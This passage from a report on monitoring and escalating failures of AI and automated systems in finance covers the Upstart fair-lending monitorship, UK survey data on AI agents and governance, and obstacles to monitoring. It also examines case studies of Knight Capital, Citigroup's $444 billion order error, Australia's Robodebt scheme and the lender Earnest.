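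In December 2020 Upstart signed an agreement with the campaign group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation. The agreement required Upstart to hire the law firm Relman Colfax as a neutral monitor for two years from its first periodic report (NAACP Legal Defense Fund, 2020). The monitor would choose the tests after consulting all three parties and checking what data Upstart kept. Because the arrangement rested on this agreement, the monitor could recommend changes but not order them.

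The fourth and last public report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), describes how Upstart gave the monitor access to data and modelling techniques from its real lending business. The two sides had to design safeguards for confidential information, which made the testing much slower and more laborious than an internal check would have been.

Before any testing began, Upstart stopped grouping colleges by their students' average admission-test scores and grouped them by graduates' average income instead. It also adjusted the income figures so that colleges where at least 80% of students belonged to one racial group had the same average as the rest.

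The monitor then looked for proxies, which are variables that predict repayment solely or largely because they reveal something like an applicant's race. It found no sign that any single variable was likely to work this way for race, national origin or sex. Some variables could predict whether a borrower was 62 or older, but the monitor found no evidence that this explained most of their value to the model. The monitor acknowledged that it tested variables only one at a time, so the test could miss cases where a machine-learning model combines harmless-looking variables into a proxy.

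The monitor compared groups' approval rates using the same kind of ratio that our lender used for its districts, and treated a disparity as large enough to matter if the ratio was below 0.90. For example, if a lender approved 40% of white applicants, an approval rate below 36% for Black applicants would count. The monitor did find a disparity in approval rates for Black applicants that was statistically significant and large enough to matter. It also found some differences in interest rates for Black, Hispanic and female applicants, but they were too small to meet its standard.

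National Mortgage News, in *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*, quoted the company's reply that such disparities were "an industry-wide challenge driven by decades of racial inequities". The monitor partly agreed, saying that in its experience it was not unusual for a credit model to show such a disparity for at least one group. The disparity alone does not break the law but, as the monitor understood US law, it obliges the lender to ask whether another model would meet its business needs with less harm to that group.

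The monitor searched for such a model by changing the settings and the mix of variables, and found one that was probably workable. But Upstart updated its own model before the monitor finished its analysis, so the comparison was out of date. The monitor therefore recommended a procedure for Upstart to apply to each new version instead of a particular replacement. This will often happen when an outsider takes a year to test a model that changes every few months.

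Upstart accepted most of the procedure, as Relman Colfax describes:

| What the monitor recommended | What Upstart did |
|---|---|
| Test each variable as a possible proxy | Adopted a method based on the monitor's |
| Limit variables that might reveal an applicant's age | Wrote down its existing practice as a policy, then tightened it |
| Treat an approval ratio below 0.90 as large enough to matter | Accepted |
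| Search for a fairer model whenever a disparity is that large | Accepted, but planned to use its newest search technique mainly for ratios below 0.80, because of the cost |
| Adopt a fairer model if it performs within the current model's range of uncertainty | Refused |

The refusal mattered most because it concerned when a test result would have to change the model. Suppose our lender's model scores 0.800 on a measure of accuracy, with a margin of error of 0.010, and a fairer model scores 0.794. The monitor would accept the fairer model because its score falls within that margin. Upstart preferred to measure the difference between the two models directly. If both are tested on the same applicants, much of the chance variation in the sample affects them equally and cancels out, so the difference of 0.006 might have a margin of only 0.003. On that calculation the fairer model is less accurate,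 and the lender would keep the old one.

Upstart's method is better at detecting whether a difference exists. The monitor argued that a real difference can still be too small to matter. This seems the stronger argument, though the monitor's own measure is awkward.

A small test sample produces a wide margin of error, so a lender with less data could accept a larger loss of accuracy. Deciding in advance how much accuracy the lender is willing to lose would be simpler. According to Relman Colfax, some institutions reuse the limit they apply to ordinary deterioration. A lender that lets its model's accuracy fall by 5% before rebuilding it would have trouble justifying the rejection of a fairer model over a 3% loss.

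Upstart replied that, unlike an ordinary bank, it depends on money from lenders and investors who care a great deal about accurate forecasts. The monitor's estimates of the commercial effects were mixed. The alternative model predicted defaults about as well as the existing one, but Upstart also has to predict early repayment, which cuts the interest that investors receive. The monitor conceded that a court might side with Upstart, but warned that if a fairer model must match the old one exactly, lenders will rarely adopt one, and elaborate testing could become "window-dressing".

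Upstart offered a different remedy, a special programme of lower interest rates for disadvantaged applicants, who would be identified by neighbourhood. The monitor and the two campaigning organisations declined to collaborate on the programme or endorse it, but they did not judge its merits. The monitorship ended in March 2024 with the disagreement unresolved. Protect Borrowers' announcement, *LDF, SBPC and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report* (2024), mentioned the impasse in its subheading.

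The monitorship is good evidence that outside testing can find a problem that repayment records would miss and can change a firm's procedures, but much weaker evidence that applicants benefited. Relman Colfax reports no measured rise in approvals for Black applicants, and had not verified Upstart's claim that its own approach could reduce disparities substantially. Upstart volunteered for the monitorship, and the monitor suspected that many other companies would not have shared as much.

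The CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, had asked Upstart for some of the same information. Under a plan the CFPB described, Upstart had to give notice of significant model changes, report on how its customers and the model's performance were changing, and test regularly for disparities. Notice of changes might also have kept the monitor from finishing its analysis on a model that Upstart had already replaced.

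Other field data suggest that the disparity was not unique to Upstart. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) cites research on US mortgages that found replacing a traditional model with machine learning widened the differences in credit outcomes between racial and ethnic groups, mainly because the new model was more flexible. It also cites a comparison in which algorithmic lenders charged Latino and Black borrowers higher rates than others, though the gap was smaller than at traditional lenders. An algorithmic lender could therefore have a smaller disparity than traditional lenders and still have one worth monitoring.

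### What British financial firms report

Surveys cover many more firms than the Upstart case, but in much less detail. The most useful series comes from the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British financial firms treat their customers. They published the fourth edition, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*, on 26 October 2026. Participation was voluntary, according to Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026).

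DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives the main results. The survey drew responses from 196 firms, of which 105 completed the full version with its detailed questions about agents, meaning AI systems that can take actions. Of those 105 firms, 80% had deployed agents:

| What the firm's agents do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support human decisions | 80% |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
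| Act with conditional autonomy, needing human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with limited real-time human involvement | 2% |

The last row amounts to about two firms. Even including plans for the coming year, no more than 9% expected to use agents for sensitive tasks such as making payments, executing trades or approving outcomes for customers.

The previous edition also reported a figure of 2%, but the two figures measure different things, so their match is not evidence that nothing has changed. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) surveyed 118 firms and found that 2% of their AI use cases made fully autonomous decisions. The 2026 figure is a percentage of firms and covers only agents. A firm with 50 systems, one of them autonomous, would score 2% on the first measure and count as one whole firm on the second.

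Neither figure means that people check most decisions. The 2024 edition had a separate category, "semi-autonomous", for systems that make a range of decisions alone but involve people in critical or ambiguous ones. Our lender would fit this description if its officers reviewed 1,000 applications a month and its model approved or declined the other 4,000 without review.

The 2026 results on governance are more worrying. DIGIT reports that 94% of firms in the full survey had company-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring, so at least four in ten had a policy without reporting it. Similar shares reported periodic reviews of their systems and tests for data leakage.

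In 2024, 88% of firms using AI measured effectiveness with accuracy or related statistics, 74% with operational efficiency, and 72% with robustness and stability. The two editions asked different questions of different firms, so comparing them doesn't prove that monitoring has declined. A firm that calculates accuracy once a year might also reasonably not call that ongoing monitoring. The three most common measures in 2024 all concern how well the system works for the firm, and none of them would have revealed the disparity at Upstart.

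Outside suppliers provided 39% of the AI systems in the 2026 survey and 53% of those that firms considered highly material, up from 35% two years earlier. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, relaying a Financial Times report in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), reported that only 24% of firms in the survey said they understood these outside systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on their suppliers' assurances about safety. A lender that relied on such assurances would be trusting its supplier to notice when the model stops working on the lender's own applicants.

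All these figures are self-reported. A firm can truthfully report monitoring if it has a dashboard that nobody checks, and the firms that completed the long questionnaire may be better organised than those that gave up halfway. If so, the true share with ongoing monitoring is below half. The Bank and the FCA present the results as evidence about the participating firms and caution against direct comparisons with earlier years.

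Supervisors can inspect what a firm does, so their findings could correct some of this. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) collects examples of good and poor practice from the regulator's supervisory work and contact with industry. A media alert reproduced in Wraight's *Data Quality for AI Governance* (2026) summarised an FCA paper as finding "weak oversight, unclear accountability and monitoring gaps". Firms can learn what to avoid from such examples, but not how common each fault is.

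### Agents without a governance framework

In May 2026, Aldridge and Krawciw polled finance professionals on LinkedIn, and 88% reported that they had no operational governance framework for agentic AI. None said they were unaware of such AI in their institution or industry.

The poll was informal and its respondents were self-selected. The published description doesn't give the number of respondents or the wording of the question. "Operational" could mean a tested procedure for stopping an agent or just a document in force. Aldridge and Krawciw argue that people interested in AI were more likely to answer, so the true gap is probably wider. It could as easily be narrower, because people frustrated by their employer's lack of governance also have a reason to respond. Several respondents may work for the same bank, and some may not know what their bank's risk department does. The 88% is best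 read as a sign that many professionals are dissatisfied.

Their second piece of evidence, public regulatory filings by 100 of the largest US money managers, is stronger because anyone can check it. Seventy-five of the managers disclosed some use of AI, but only 24 of those also disclosed a formal policy for governing it. That is 32%, compared with 94% of the British firms in the 2026 survey.

Most of this difference could come from the method. The British survey asked about policies directly, whereas an American manager could have a policy and leave it out of a filing. The firms and countries also differ. The two percentages give some idea of how much the result can depend on whether someone asks firms about their policies or reads what they volunteer. We can't tell from either percentage whether a policy has ever caused anyone to stop a system.

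### Obstacles that practitioners describe

Rao and colleagues' NIST report is more useful than a survey for learning why firms with policies might still not monitor their AI systems. The team started with 23 papers, then held three workshops in April and May 2025. About 200 outside experts from universities and industry attended, along with specialists from more than ten federal agencies. The team expanded the literature to 87 papers by following citations and participants' suggestions. Two reviewers then used near-verbatim notes to sort the participants' remarks into themes.

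Participants repeatedly raised the lack of trusted standards. One said it was "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how". Measures also vary so much between uses that firms struggle to build common tools. A credit model has an obvious outcome to measure, but a chatbot that answers customers' questions may not. Our lender's problem is more often that it learns the outcome a year late.

Poor visibility along the supply chain is harder for a lender to fix alone. A model's developer may not know how customers use it, and customers may not know what the developer has changed. Aldridge and Krawciw describe a hypothetical fund that trades on signals from a supplier's language model. When the supplier upgrades the model, the fund's returns shift, even though every component still works and no alert goes off. The same could happen at our lender if a credit bureau changed how it calculated an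 input. The lender would see the scores move and might spend weeks looking for a change in its applicants.

Rao and colleagues also report fragmented logs. When a system runs across several services, its records end up in different places and may be hard to combine. If our lender's application form, scoring model and officers' decisions each used a different reference number, the lender could count overrides and missing bureau files separately, but it could not discover that most of the overrides involved missing files, the pattern that would have led it to the broken feed.

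Some obstacles come from inside the firm. Participants described pressure to release products quickly, customers unwilling to pay for monitoring, and a shortage of people who know what to measure. One complained that an organisation could take months to approve even a low-risk field study. Others mentioned the "streetlight effect", in which people study whatever they have data on. A lender, for example, has plenty of data on the borrowers it approved, so it will tend to study them.

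Participants also found it unclear what anyone should do when an anomaly appears, so even a working monitor may not lead to action. This may be the most important obstacle to escalation, and a better detector would not remove it. If our lender's default count exceeds its limit and no one knows who has the authority to suspend the model, the staff will probably ask for another month of data.

These findings make a good checklist of what can go wrong. They cannot be used to rank the obstacles by frequency or severity, because the participants were already interested in monitoring and many had generative AI in mind. Compared with the literature, workshop participants spoke relatively more about how people interact with AI systems and relatively less about security, which suggests where research has lagged behind practice.

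### The limits of incident databases

Incident databases collect reports of AI systems that caused or nearly caused harm, but they are only a limited alternative to firms' descriptions of themselves. One NIST participant objected that the incidents are "so dependent on news coverage". Each database also uses its own criteria, there is no central body to report to, and firms have little incentive to report their own failures. This helps explain why firms' own monitoring revealed so few of the failures that Mumtaz and colleagues studied.

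The news is more likely to cover a chatbot that insults a customer than a model that approves too few people from one group, because the insult is easier to report and makes a better story. Suppose a fault causes our lender to decline an extra 100 creditworthy applicants a month. Each receives an ordinary letter and has no way to know about the other 99. After a year, the fault has affected 1,200 people, but there may still be no recorded incidents. Rao and colleagues cite the same concern about harms spread so thinly that nobody can observe them in an individual case.

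Databases also lack a denominator, the total number of decisions AI systems made. If recorded incidents in lending doubled, the cause could be worse models, more lenders using AI, or more journalists covering it. The records are useful for learning how failures happen and which ones outsiders can detect, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often AI makes bad decisions. A lender's absence from them is only weak evidence that its systems work well.

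### Is monitoring worth its cost?

NIST's participants mentioned the "significant costs of comprehensive monitoring", and some thought firms might avoid monitoring for this reason. Computing power is part of the expense for generative AI, especially when an agent works through a long task. Scoring 5,000 loan applications a month takes very little computing, so our lender would pay mainly for staff.

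If two analysts and their software cost 25,000 a month, the lender would spend 300,000 a year on monitoring, or about 3% of its net gain. Catching a rise in the default rate from 3% to 4% after two months instead of twelve would save it about 1.32 million, including the lost earnings. One such catch every four years or so would therefore cover the programme's cost. This ignores the cost of false alarms, but also any benefit to customers.

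A full monitoring programme would not be worth the cost for a lender one-tenth the size. Catching the same problem early would save it only 132,000. If its programme cost half as much, or 150,000 a year, it would need to catch more than one such problem every year to break even. It would also detect problems later, because a rise from six defaults a month to eight is hard to distinguish from chance.

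The usual reply is that small firms can share the work. If ten small lenders use the same supplier's model, the supplier can pool results from 2,000 loans a month. This spreads the cost and gives them the larger lender's statistical power, although averaging could hide a fault at one lender. The lenders could also track only the measures most likely to change a decision. Cost is therefore a strong objection to comprehensive monitoring everywhere, but a weak one to a few well-chosen measures at a lender of moderate size.

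### Privacy

Pooling results means sharing customer records, which raises the other main objection, privacy. Rao and colleagues cite warnings that activity logs can contain personal data that a firm may not legally share without consent, and that times and details can identify someone even after the firm removes the name. More detailed monitoring tends to reveal more about individuals. Declined applicants have particular reason to object if a lender keeps their files for years, because they got nothing from it.

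Firms can reduce the risk by sharing totals instead of individual records, or by keeping the analysis inside the organisation that already holds the data. Our lender needs an applicant's income and credit history to make its decision, so using them again to check the model is relatively unintrusive. Outside scrutiny is more difficult. Relman Colfax recommends that governments set up secure access for selected researchers, which could spare each firm from designing its own safeguards.

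Aggregation does not help when the necessary information is missing. The monitor had to estimate some applicants' racial or ethnic group, and it left out American Indian, Alaska Native and multiracial applicants because their estimates were too unreliable. Those applicants kept a little more privacy, but nobody could check whether the model treated them fairly. US mortgage lenders already report data in which borrowers identify their own group, and Relman Colfax would like similar reporting for personal loans. Where the law allows it, a lender could ask applicants to identify their group, make the answer optional, and keep it from the model and the officers who decide.

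## Case reports: warnings that did not stop the harm, and some that did

Official investigations can show how a firm's staff responded to a warning, which surveys rarely can, because investigators can obtain internal emails, system logs and testimony. From these they can establish who knew what and when, sometimes to the minute. Four well-documented cases are a trading failure at the American broker Knight Capital in 2012, a mistaken share sale at Citigroup's London business in 2022, Australia's Robodebt scheme for reclaiming welfare payments, and underwriting at the US student lender Earnest, which settled with Massachusetts in 2025.

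Knight's order router, Citigroup's trading software and Robodebt's debt calculation used no machine learning and followed fixed rules that people wrote. The Massachusetts settlement treats Earnest's underwriting models as AI, but the one at the centre of the discrimination claim began as a scorecard whose variables and weights people chose by hand.

The cases still bear on escalation, because any system needs someone who reads its warnings and has the power to act on them. The warnings in the two trading cases should have been easier to interpret than those about AI decisions. An order for more than 7,000 times the intended amount is plainly a mistake once someone looks at it, whereas a lender that sees 70 defaults when it expected 60 may have a faulty model or just bad luck.

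### Knight Capital's unread emails

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, sent out millions of unintended orders in 45 minutes. It eventually lost over $460 million on the resulting trades. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), traces the loss to code that Knight had stopped using nine years earlier.

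Knight's router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. An old function in the router, Power Peg, had once counted the shares traded so that it would stop when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting step to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. In late July 2012 a technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work. The new code reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg, so when customers' orders reached the eighth server on 1 August, they started the old function, which no longer had a way to stop.

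At 8:01 a.m., 89 minutes before the market opened, one of Knight's internal systems began emailing a group of staff about an error labelled "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these emails before the opening, and nobody acted on them. Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. The SEC concluded that Knight could have prevented the loss by making the emails part of its monitoring.

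Once trading began, senior staff noticed a large position building up in an account that held unmatched trades. The account had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not stop any orders. The monitoring screen did not display the limits, so whoever was watching had to know them. The screen's figures also lagged when trading was heavy.

Knight relied mainly on its technology staff to respond, but had given them no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. They looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which started Power Peg on those servers too. By the end, 212 customer orders had produced 4 million trades. Knight lost about $10 million a minute, so a rule that let any of several people disconnect the router before investigating would have saved a great deal of money.

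Knight had received a smaller warning ten months earlier, when a trading desk mistakenly used test data to generate real price quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that problem but did not ask whether its other systems could send wrong orders. After the 2012 loss, the SEC required Knight to hire an independent consultant to review its software releases, its trading limits and its response to incidents. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

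Our lender could easily have an inbox like Knight's. If its credit-bureau feed failed, the software might email an error message to a group address that everyone assumes someone else reads. The lender would have more time to respond than Knight did, because a rise in its default rate from 3% to 4% costs it about 4,400 a day. A person who reads the message the next morning can still prevent most of the damage.

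### Citigroup's 711 warnings

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup meant to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for their value, and so created an order worth $444 billion. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) contains enough detail to reconstruct the morning:

| Time | What happened |
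|---|---|
| 08:48 | The desk that monitors orders from internal traders hands over to another desk because of staff leave |
| 08:54 | The trader enters the order |
| 08:56 | A pop-up lists 711 warnings, and the trader overrides all those that can be overridden |
| 08:56 | The covering desk's screen receives 284 alerts about large orders within six seconds |
| 09:07 | The trader checks a separate risk screen and sees an unexpected position that is growing quickly |
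| 09:10 | After several attempts, the trader cancels the order |
| 09:31 | A risk team emails the covering desk about the incident |
| About 13:30 | Having had no reply, the risk team follows up |

The trader checked the size of the order before sending it. But a data feed had failed, and the software had replaced the missing index price of $7,684.40 with −1. The field that should have shown $444 billion therefore showed −58,000,000. The trader was expecting 58 million and took this as confirmation that the size was right.

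The pop-up was badly designed. It showed only 18 of its 711 lines at a time, and the trader could override the rest without scrolling. One line should have warned about the total value, but it showed only that the system could not calculate it, again because of the missing data. A final box did show a total of about $196 billion, but the trader clicked "OK".

Citigroup had given its traders reason to ignore such messages. In November 2020, another trader had clicked through a warning and explained that traders often received that pop-up because of problems with market data and price limits. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which is responsible for the soundness of British banks and large investment firms, describes this incident and several other earlier warnings in its *Final Notice* (2024). In August 2020, 21 months before the $444 billion order, Citigroup's internal auditors reported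 that managers of other share-trading desks were not monitoring overrides in the same order-entry software, and warned that mistaken orders could disrupt the market. The regulator had also repeatedly criticised the firm's trading controls.

The desk covering the monitoring that day normally monitored clients' orders, and it did not escalate the alerts. As European share prices fell, its staff called other trading desks and read the news to find out why. They learned that a Citigroup order was the cause only when a senior manager told them, after the trader had cancelled it. The risk team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders, so the team saw only a small part of the problem.

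Automatic controls worked much better than the people. Blocks that no trader could override removed $248 billion from the order before it left the order-entry system. The trading algorithm's software then rejected another $7 billion and suspended $163 billion during trading. Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares and lost $48 million.

The firm could have avoided even this loss. Its New York desk had blocked baskets above a set total value since 2013, but its London desk had no such block. The London business also had a control that suspended trading in a share after a large price movement, but staff had raised its threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and nobody had reviewed it since.

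Within 11 days of the mistake, Citigroup had added the missing block in London, lowered the limit for each share in a basket from $2 billion to $250 million, and returned the price threshold to 5%. The speed of these changes suggests that technical difficulty had not prevented Citigroup from making them earlier. In 2024 the two regulators fined it a total of about £61.6 million.

### A fault that the stock exchange noticed

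The closest case to an early catch in these documents happened at the same Citigroup business a year earlier. In January 2021 the firm decided to switch off some checks in its order router because another system already performed them. Because of a software bug, this also switched off the control against duplicate orders. In May a client's order set off a stream of about 600 orders a second. Citigroup's monitoring staff saw nothing unusual because the bug had disabled the control that should have alerted them.

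The exchange noticed the abnormal orders at 14:27. A Citigroup support team got approval from the trading desk and cancelled the client's original order, which stopped all the others, by 14:45. At 600 orders a second, the router would have taken about half an hour to generate its 1,066,493 orders, so the exchange probably noticed within about 12 minutes of the start. The firm found and corrected the cause within two days.

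This is a mixed example of monitoring, since Citigroup needed an outsider to find its fault. But the response worked. The support team knew whose approval it needed, got it quickly, and could stop everything with a single action. The exchange could see the problem because it had its own records and did not depend on Citigroup's alarms. A credit bureau might help a lender in a similar way if it notices a sudden fall in the number of files the lender requests.

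### Robodebt's five years of legal warnings

Robodebt lasted much longer, although a serious warning came before it started. The scheme took a welfare recipient's annual income from tax records, divided it evenly across the year's 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported earning each fortnight. If the average was higher, the recipient had to either repay part of their benefits or show that they had not under-reported their income.

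Suppose someone earned 2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost their job and claimed benefits for the other half. Their income for the year averaged 1,000 a fortnight. They had truthfully reported earning nothing while unemployed, but the calculation implied that they had concealed 1,000 in each of those fortnights. The scheme looked for debts going back to 2010–11, so many people would have needed payslips several years old to prove otherwise.

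The Department of Social Services was responsible for policy, and the Department of Human Services designed and ran the scheme. In November 2014, Social Services received legal advice that averaging was not consistent with the legislation, according to LSJ, an Australian legal magazine.

Ministers had not yet approved the scheme and could still have stopped it. But the proposal that went to a cabinet committee in March 2015 disclosed neither the averaging nor the legal problem, according to the Royal Commission, a public inquiry that reported in 2023. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) summarises that finding. SBS's *Legal advice showed the robodebt scheme needed changes to proceed* reported evidence to the inquiry that officials had not passed on the legal advice. However, the Royal Commission found that Mark Withnell, a senior official in the department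 that ran the scheme, knew the policy department considered averaging unlawful. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that Withnell had intentionally misled the policy department's staff while the proposal was being prepared.

By the end of 2016 the scheme faced heavy public criticism, and in early 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, examined it. This was a second chance to stop the scheme, but Serena Wilson, a senior official in the policy department, did not mention the 2014 advice when she met the Ombudsman's staff. The Ombudsman later received that advice, along with a newer opinion that supported averaging and a false explanation that the scheme had changed in the meantime. The Royal Commission found that the newer opinion was wrong and that its author had been under pressure. In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme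 complied with the law, and the scheme resumed after a pause for improvements.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It did not refer either official for prosecution, because it lacked enough admissible evidence, and it cleared the other four people it had investigated. The case matters for escalation because the Ombudsman relied on the departments under investigation for evidence about them, and their misleading answers led an independent review to provide official reassurance.

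Meanwhile, case escalation worked for some people. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* recounts that tribunals repeatedly ruled against averaging. But a tribunal could only set aside the debt in front of it, and the department kept using the same calculation for everyone else.

Correcting an individual case could help keep a faulty system running. In 2019 Madeleine Masterton challenged a debt of about $40,000 in court. InDaily's *Department ignored legal advice on robodebt* (2022) reports that the department, which had been advised in March that the scheme was probably unlawful, dropped the debt and so avoided a ruling on averaging. Our lender would do the same, though less deliberately, if it corrected the files of applicants who call but left its credit-bureau feed broken.

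The Solicitor-General, the government's most senior legal adviser, advised in September 2019 that aspects of the scheme were unlawful. In November, five years after the original advice, the government announced that it would stop raising debts based solely on averaging (APRA, *Robodebt Royal Commission*, 2024). By then the scheme had recovered over 750 million Australian dollars from nearly 400,000 people. The government cancelled the remaining debts based on averaging and promised to repay what it had wrongly collected. The inquiry heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

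The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that any proposal that depends on legal advice about whether the law must change should state whether the government's own solicitor has reviewed and agreed with that advice. This would make it harder to leave a known objection out of the papers ministers see, but it would not help much if officials were still willing to mislead them.

### What Earnest did not test

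The main problem at Earnest was that nobody had looked for the harm. Earnest makes and refinances student loans, and uses models to approve applicants and set their interest rates. In July 2025 it agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations by the Massachusetts Attorney General (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). Earnest denies the allegations and did not admit breaking the law, so the following account is the Attorney General's.

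Until September 2017, Earnest's refinancing model used the average default rate among former students of the applicant's college. This made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than white applicants to lose points. Comparing approval rates and loan terms between groups could have revealed the difference, but according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, Earnest had not tested its models for such effects. Earnest also designed a later model, for new student loans, at least partly to reproduce its refinancing decisions, so an undetected bias could have carried over into another product.

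Earnest had some rules that should have produced warnings. Exceptions to the model's recommendations required approval from a senior credit officer or committee, but until 2018 underwriters could in practice override the model themselves, and they had no set way to record why. Some staff worried in internal chats that colleagues were misapplying adjustments to the scores. Another rule required the compliance officer to receive written certification that each new lending criterion met the fair-lending policy, but the officer never received any. If the compliance officer had kept a list of new criteria, the missing certificates would have been an obvious reason to escalate.

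The problem was also hard for declined applicants to spot. Employees chose the reasons in decline letters from a menu that at times left out educational factors, so they sometimes gave a different reason. When a later model failed to generate a specific reason, an employee had to supply one but could not see why the model had declined the applicant.

One alleged fault was that, until June 2023, Earnest automatically rejected applicants who were neither citizens nor green card holders, before it assessed whether they could repay. Anyone who read the list of automatic rules could have questioned this one without statistics. A lender should therefore review its written rules as well as its results.

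The settlement requires Earnest to do much of what was missing:

- Test its models and automatic decline rules for unfair effects every year, and again after certain "trigger events".
- Record each application's inputs, the model's prediction, how Earnest used it, the decision, the price and any later missed payments.
- Document underwriters' decisions, keep the records for at least four years, and review those decisions annually.
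- Appoint a team to oversee its algorithms, with a named chairperson, and let staff report concerns about bias without reprisals.
- Check that the reasons in decline letters are specific and accurate.

Earnest must also stop using the college default rate. It has up to 330 days to review its compliance, correct any problems and report to the Attorney General, and must then report annually for three years.

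These requirements are useful, but the trigger events are weaker than the name suggests. The settlement's examples include a model update, a credible employee complaint and new regulatory guidance. These events trigger more testing, and none of them is a measured result, such as an approval ratio below a set limit. Earnest must modify its models as necessary to comply with the law, but the settlement sets no number that would oblige it to restrict or suspend one. Upstart's monitor went further by treating an approval ratio below 0.90 as a reason to search for a fairer model.

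The settlement also does little for past applicants. The Attorney General may spend some of the $2.5 million on consumers, but Earnest does not have to find the people it wrongly declined or reconsider their applications. By July 2025, almost eight years had passed since Earnest stopped using the college default rate, so many of them would have borrowed elsewhere by then.

### Where escalation broke down

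| Where the chain broke | Examples |
|---|---|
| No signal | Earnest did not test its models for unfair effects. Citigroup's duplicate-order control was off in May 2021. |
| A signal nobody owned | Knight's staff did not treat the 97 emails as alerts. Earnest's underwriters discussed their worries in chats. |
| A signal overridden | Citigroup's trader dismissed hundreds of warnings together. Officials withheld or misrepresented legal advice about Robodebt. |
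| An owner without power | Tribunals could cancel individual Robodebt debts but not the scheme. |

Some failures fit more than one row. At both Citigroup and Knight, an organisation chart would have shown who was responsible. Citigroup's covering desk was officially responsible for the 284 alerts, but its staff usually did a different job and did not connect the alerts with the falling market. Knight's technology staff were responsible for the faulty router but had no instructions on when to disconnect it.

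More measurement would have helped most in the cases where there was no signal. In the others, it could have made things worse by adding to messages that people were already ignoring, such as the 97 emails to Knight's staff and the 711 warnings in Citigroup's pop-up. Citigroup's trader had learned, or been allowed, to treat warnings as a formality. This was not automation bias in the usual sense, because the trader went against the software's warnings. If our lender's officers dismiss 95% of the warnings on their files, the lender should find out whether the warnings are wrong before adding more.

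Who should act also depends on how quickly harm accumulates. Knight and Citigroup had only minutes, so they needed automatic limits and someone with permission to stop trading at once. Robodebt's officials had years, and a faster alert would have made no difference because the people who knew about the problem did not want to report it. Lawyers or auditors who could take an objection to ministers without the agreement of the officials running the scheme might have stopped it in 2015.

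Our lender is somewhere in between. It can usually take a day or two to investigate, but its head of credit risk may be reluctant to suspend a model that helps meet the month's lending target. A serious alarm should therefore also go to someone whose pay does not depend on the number of loans.

### Failures that never become cases

Investigators study failures, so their reports cannot show how often escalation works. Suppose 100 firms each receive an alarm about a serious fault. Ninety fix the fault quietly, and ten ignore the alarm and suffer public losses. An investigator who examines those ten will find an ignored alarm every time, even though 90% of the alarms led to a repair.

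Hindsight also makes the important warning look more obvious than it was. The SEC knew which 97 emails mattered, but Knight's staff had probably received many similar messages on days when nothing went wrong. To judge whether ignoring the 97 emails was unreasonable, we would need to know how many automated messages staff received in a normal month and how many indicated a real fault.

Another weakness of settlements is that the firm and the authority negotiate them, and no court tests the facts. Settlements are also far rarer than faults. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that the FCA has detected failings in the use of AI at more than 200 financial companies. Very few of these failings are likely to lead to a minute-by-minute account like Citigroup's.

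According to that account, automatic controls also blocked or suspended about $418 billion of the $444 billion order, the kind of success that usually stays hidden. If they had stopped the rest before any shares changed hands, Citigroup would have had no loss and probably no fine, and outsiders might never have heard of the mistake. Firms could make this evidence less one-sided by logging near misses, including the alarm, who responded and how long the fix took, and sharing the log with their regulator.

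## Official rules: what financial firms are asked to monitor and escalate

Regulators fined Citigroup two years after its mistaken share sale, and Massachusetts settled with Earnest almost eight years after the lender dropped the disputed college variable. Monitoring rules are meant to make firms find such faults sooner, but their requirements vary widely. US federal bank regulators offer advice and promise not to criticise a bank for ignoring it. The European Union has passed binding duties for credit scoring, most of which don't start until December 2027. Britain and Singapore rely more on general duties that cover AI as well as the rest of a firm's business.

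### Model-risk guidance for American banks

For 15 years American banks worked from a 2011 letter known as SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced it with SR 26-2, set out in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance applies to complex methods, such as credit scoring, that use statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates. It excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules that are not based on such theory. By that definition, neither Robodebt's averaging nor Earnest's automatic rejection of applicants without citizenship or a green card was a model, so a bank that monitored only its models could miss faults of this kind.

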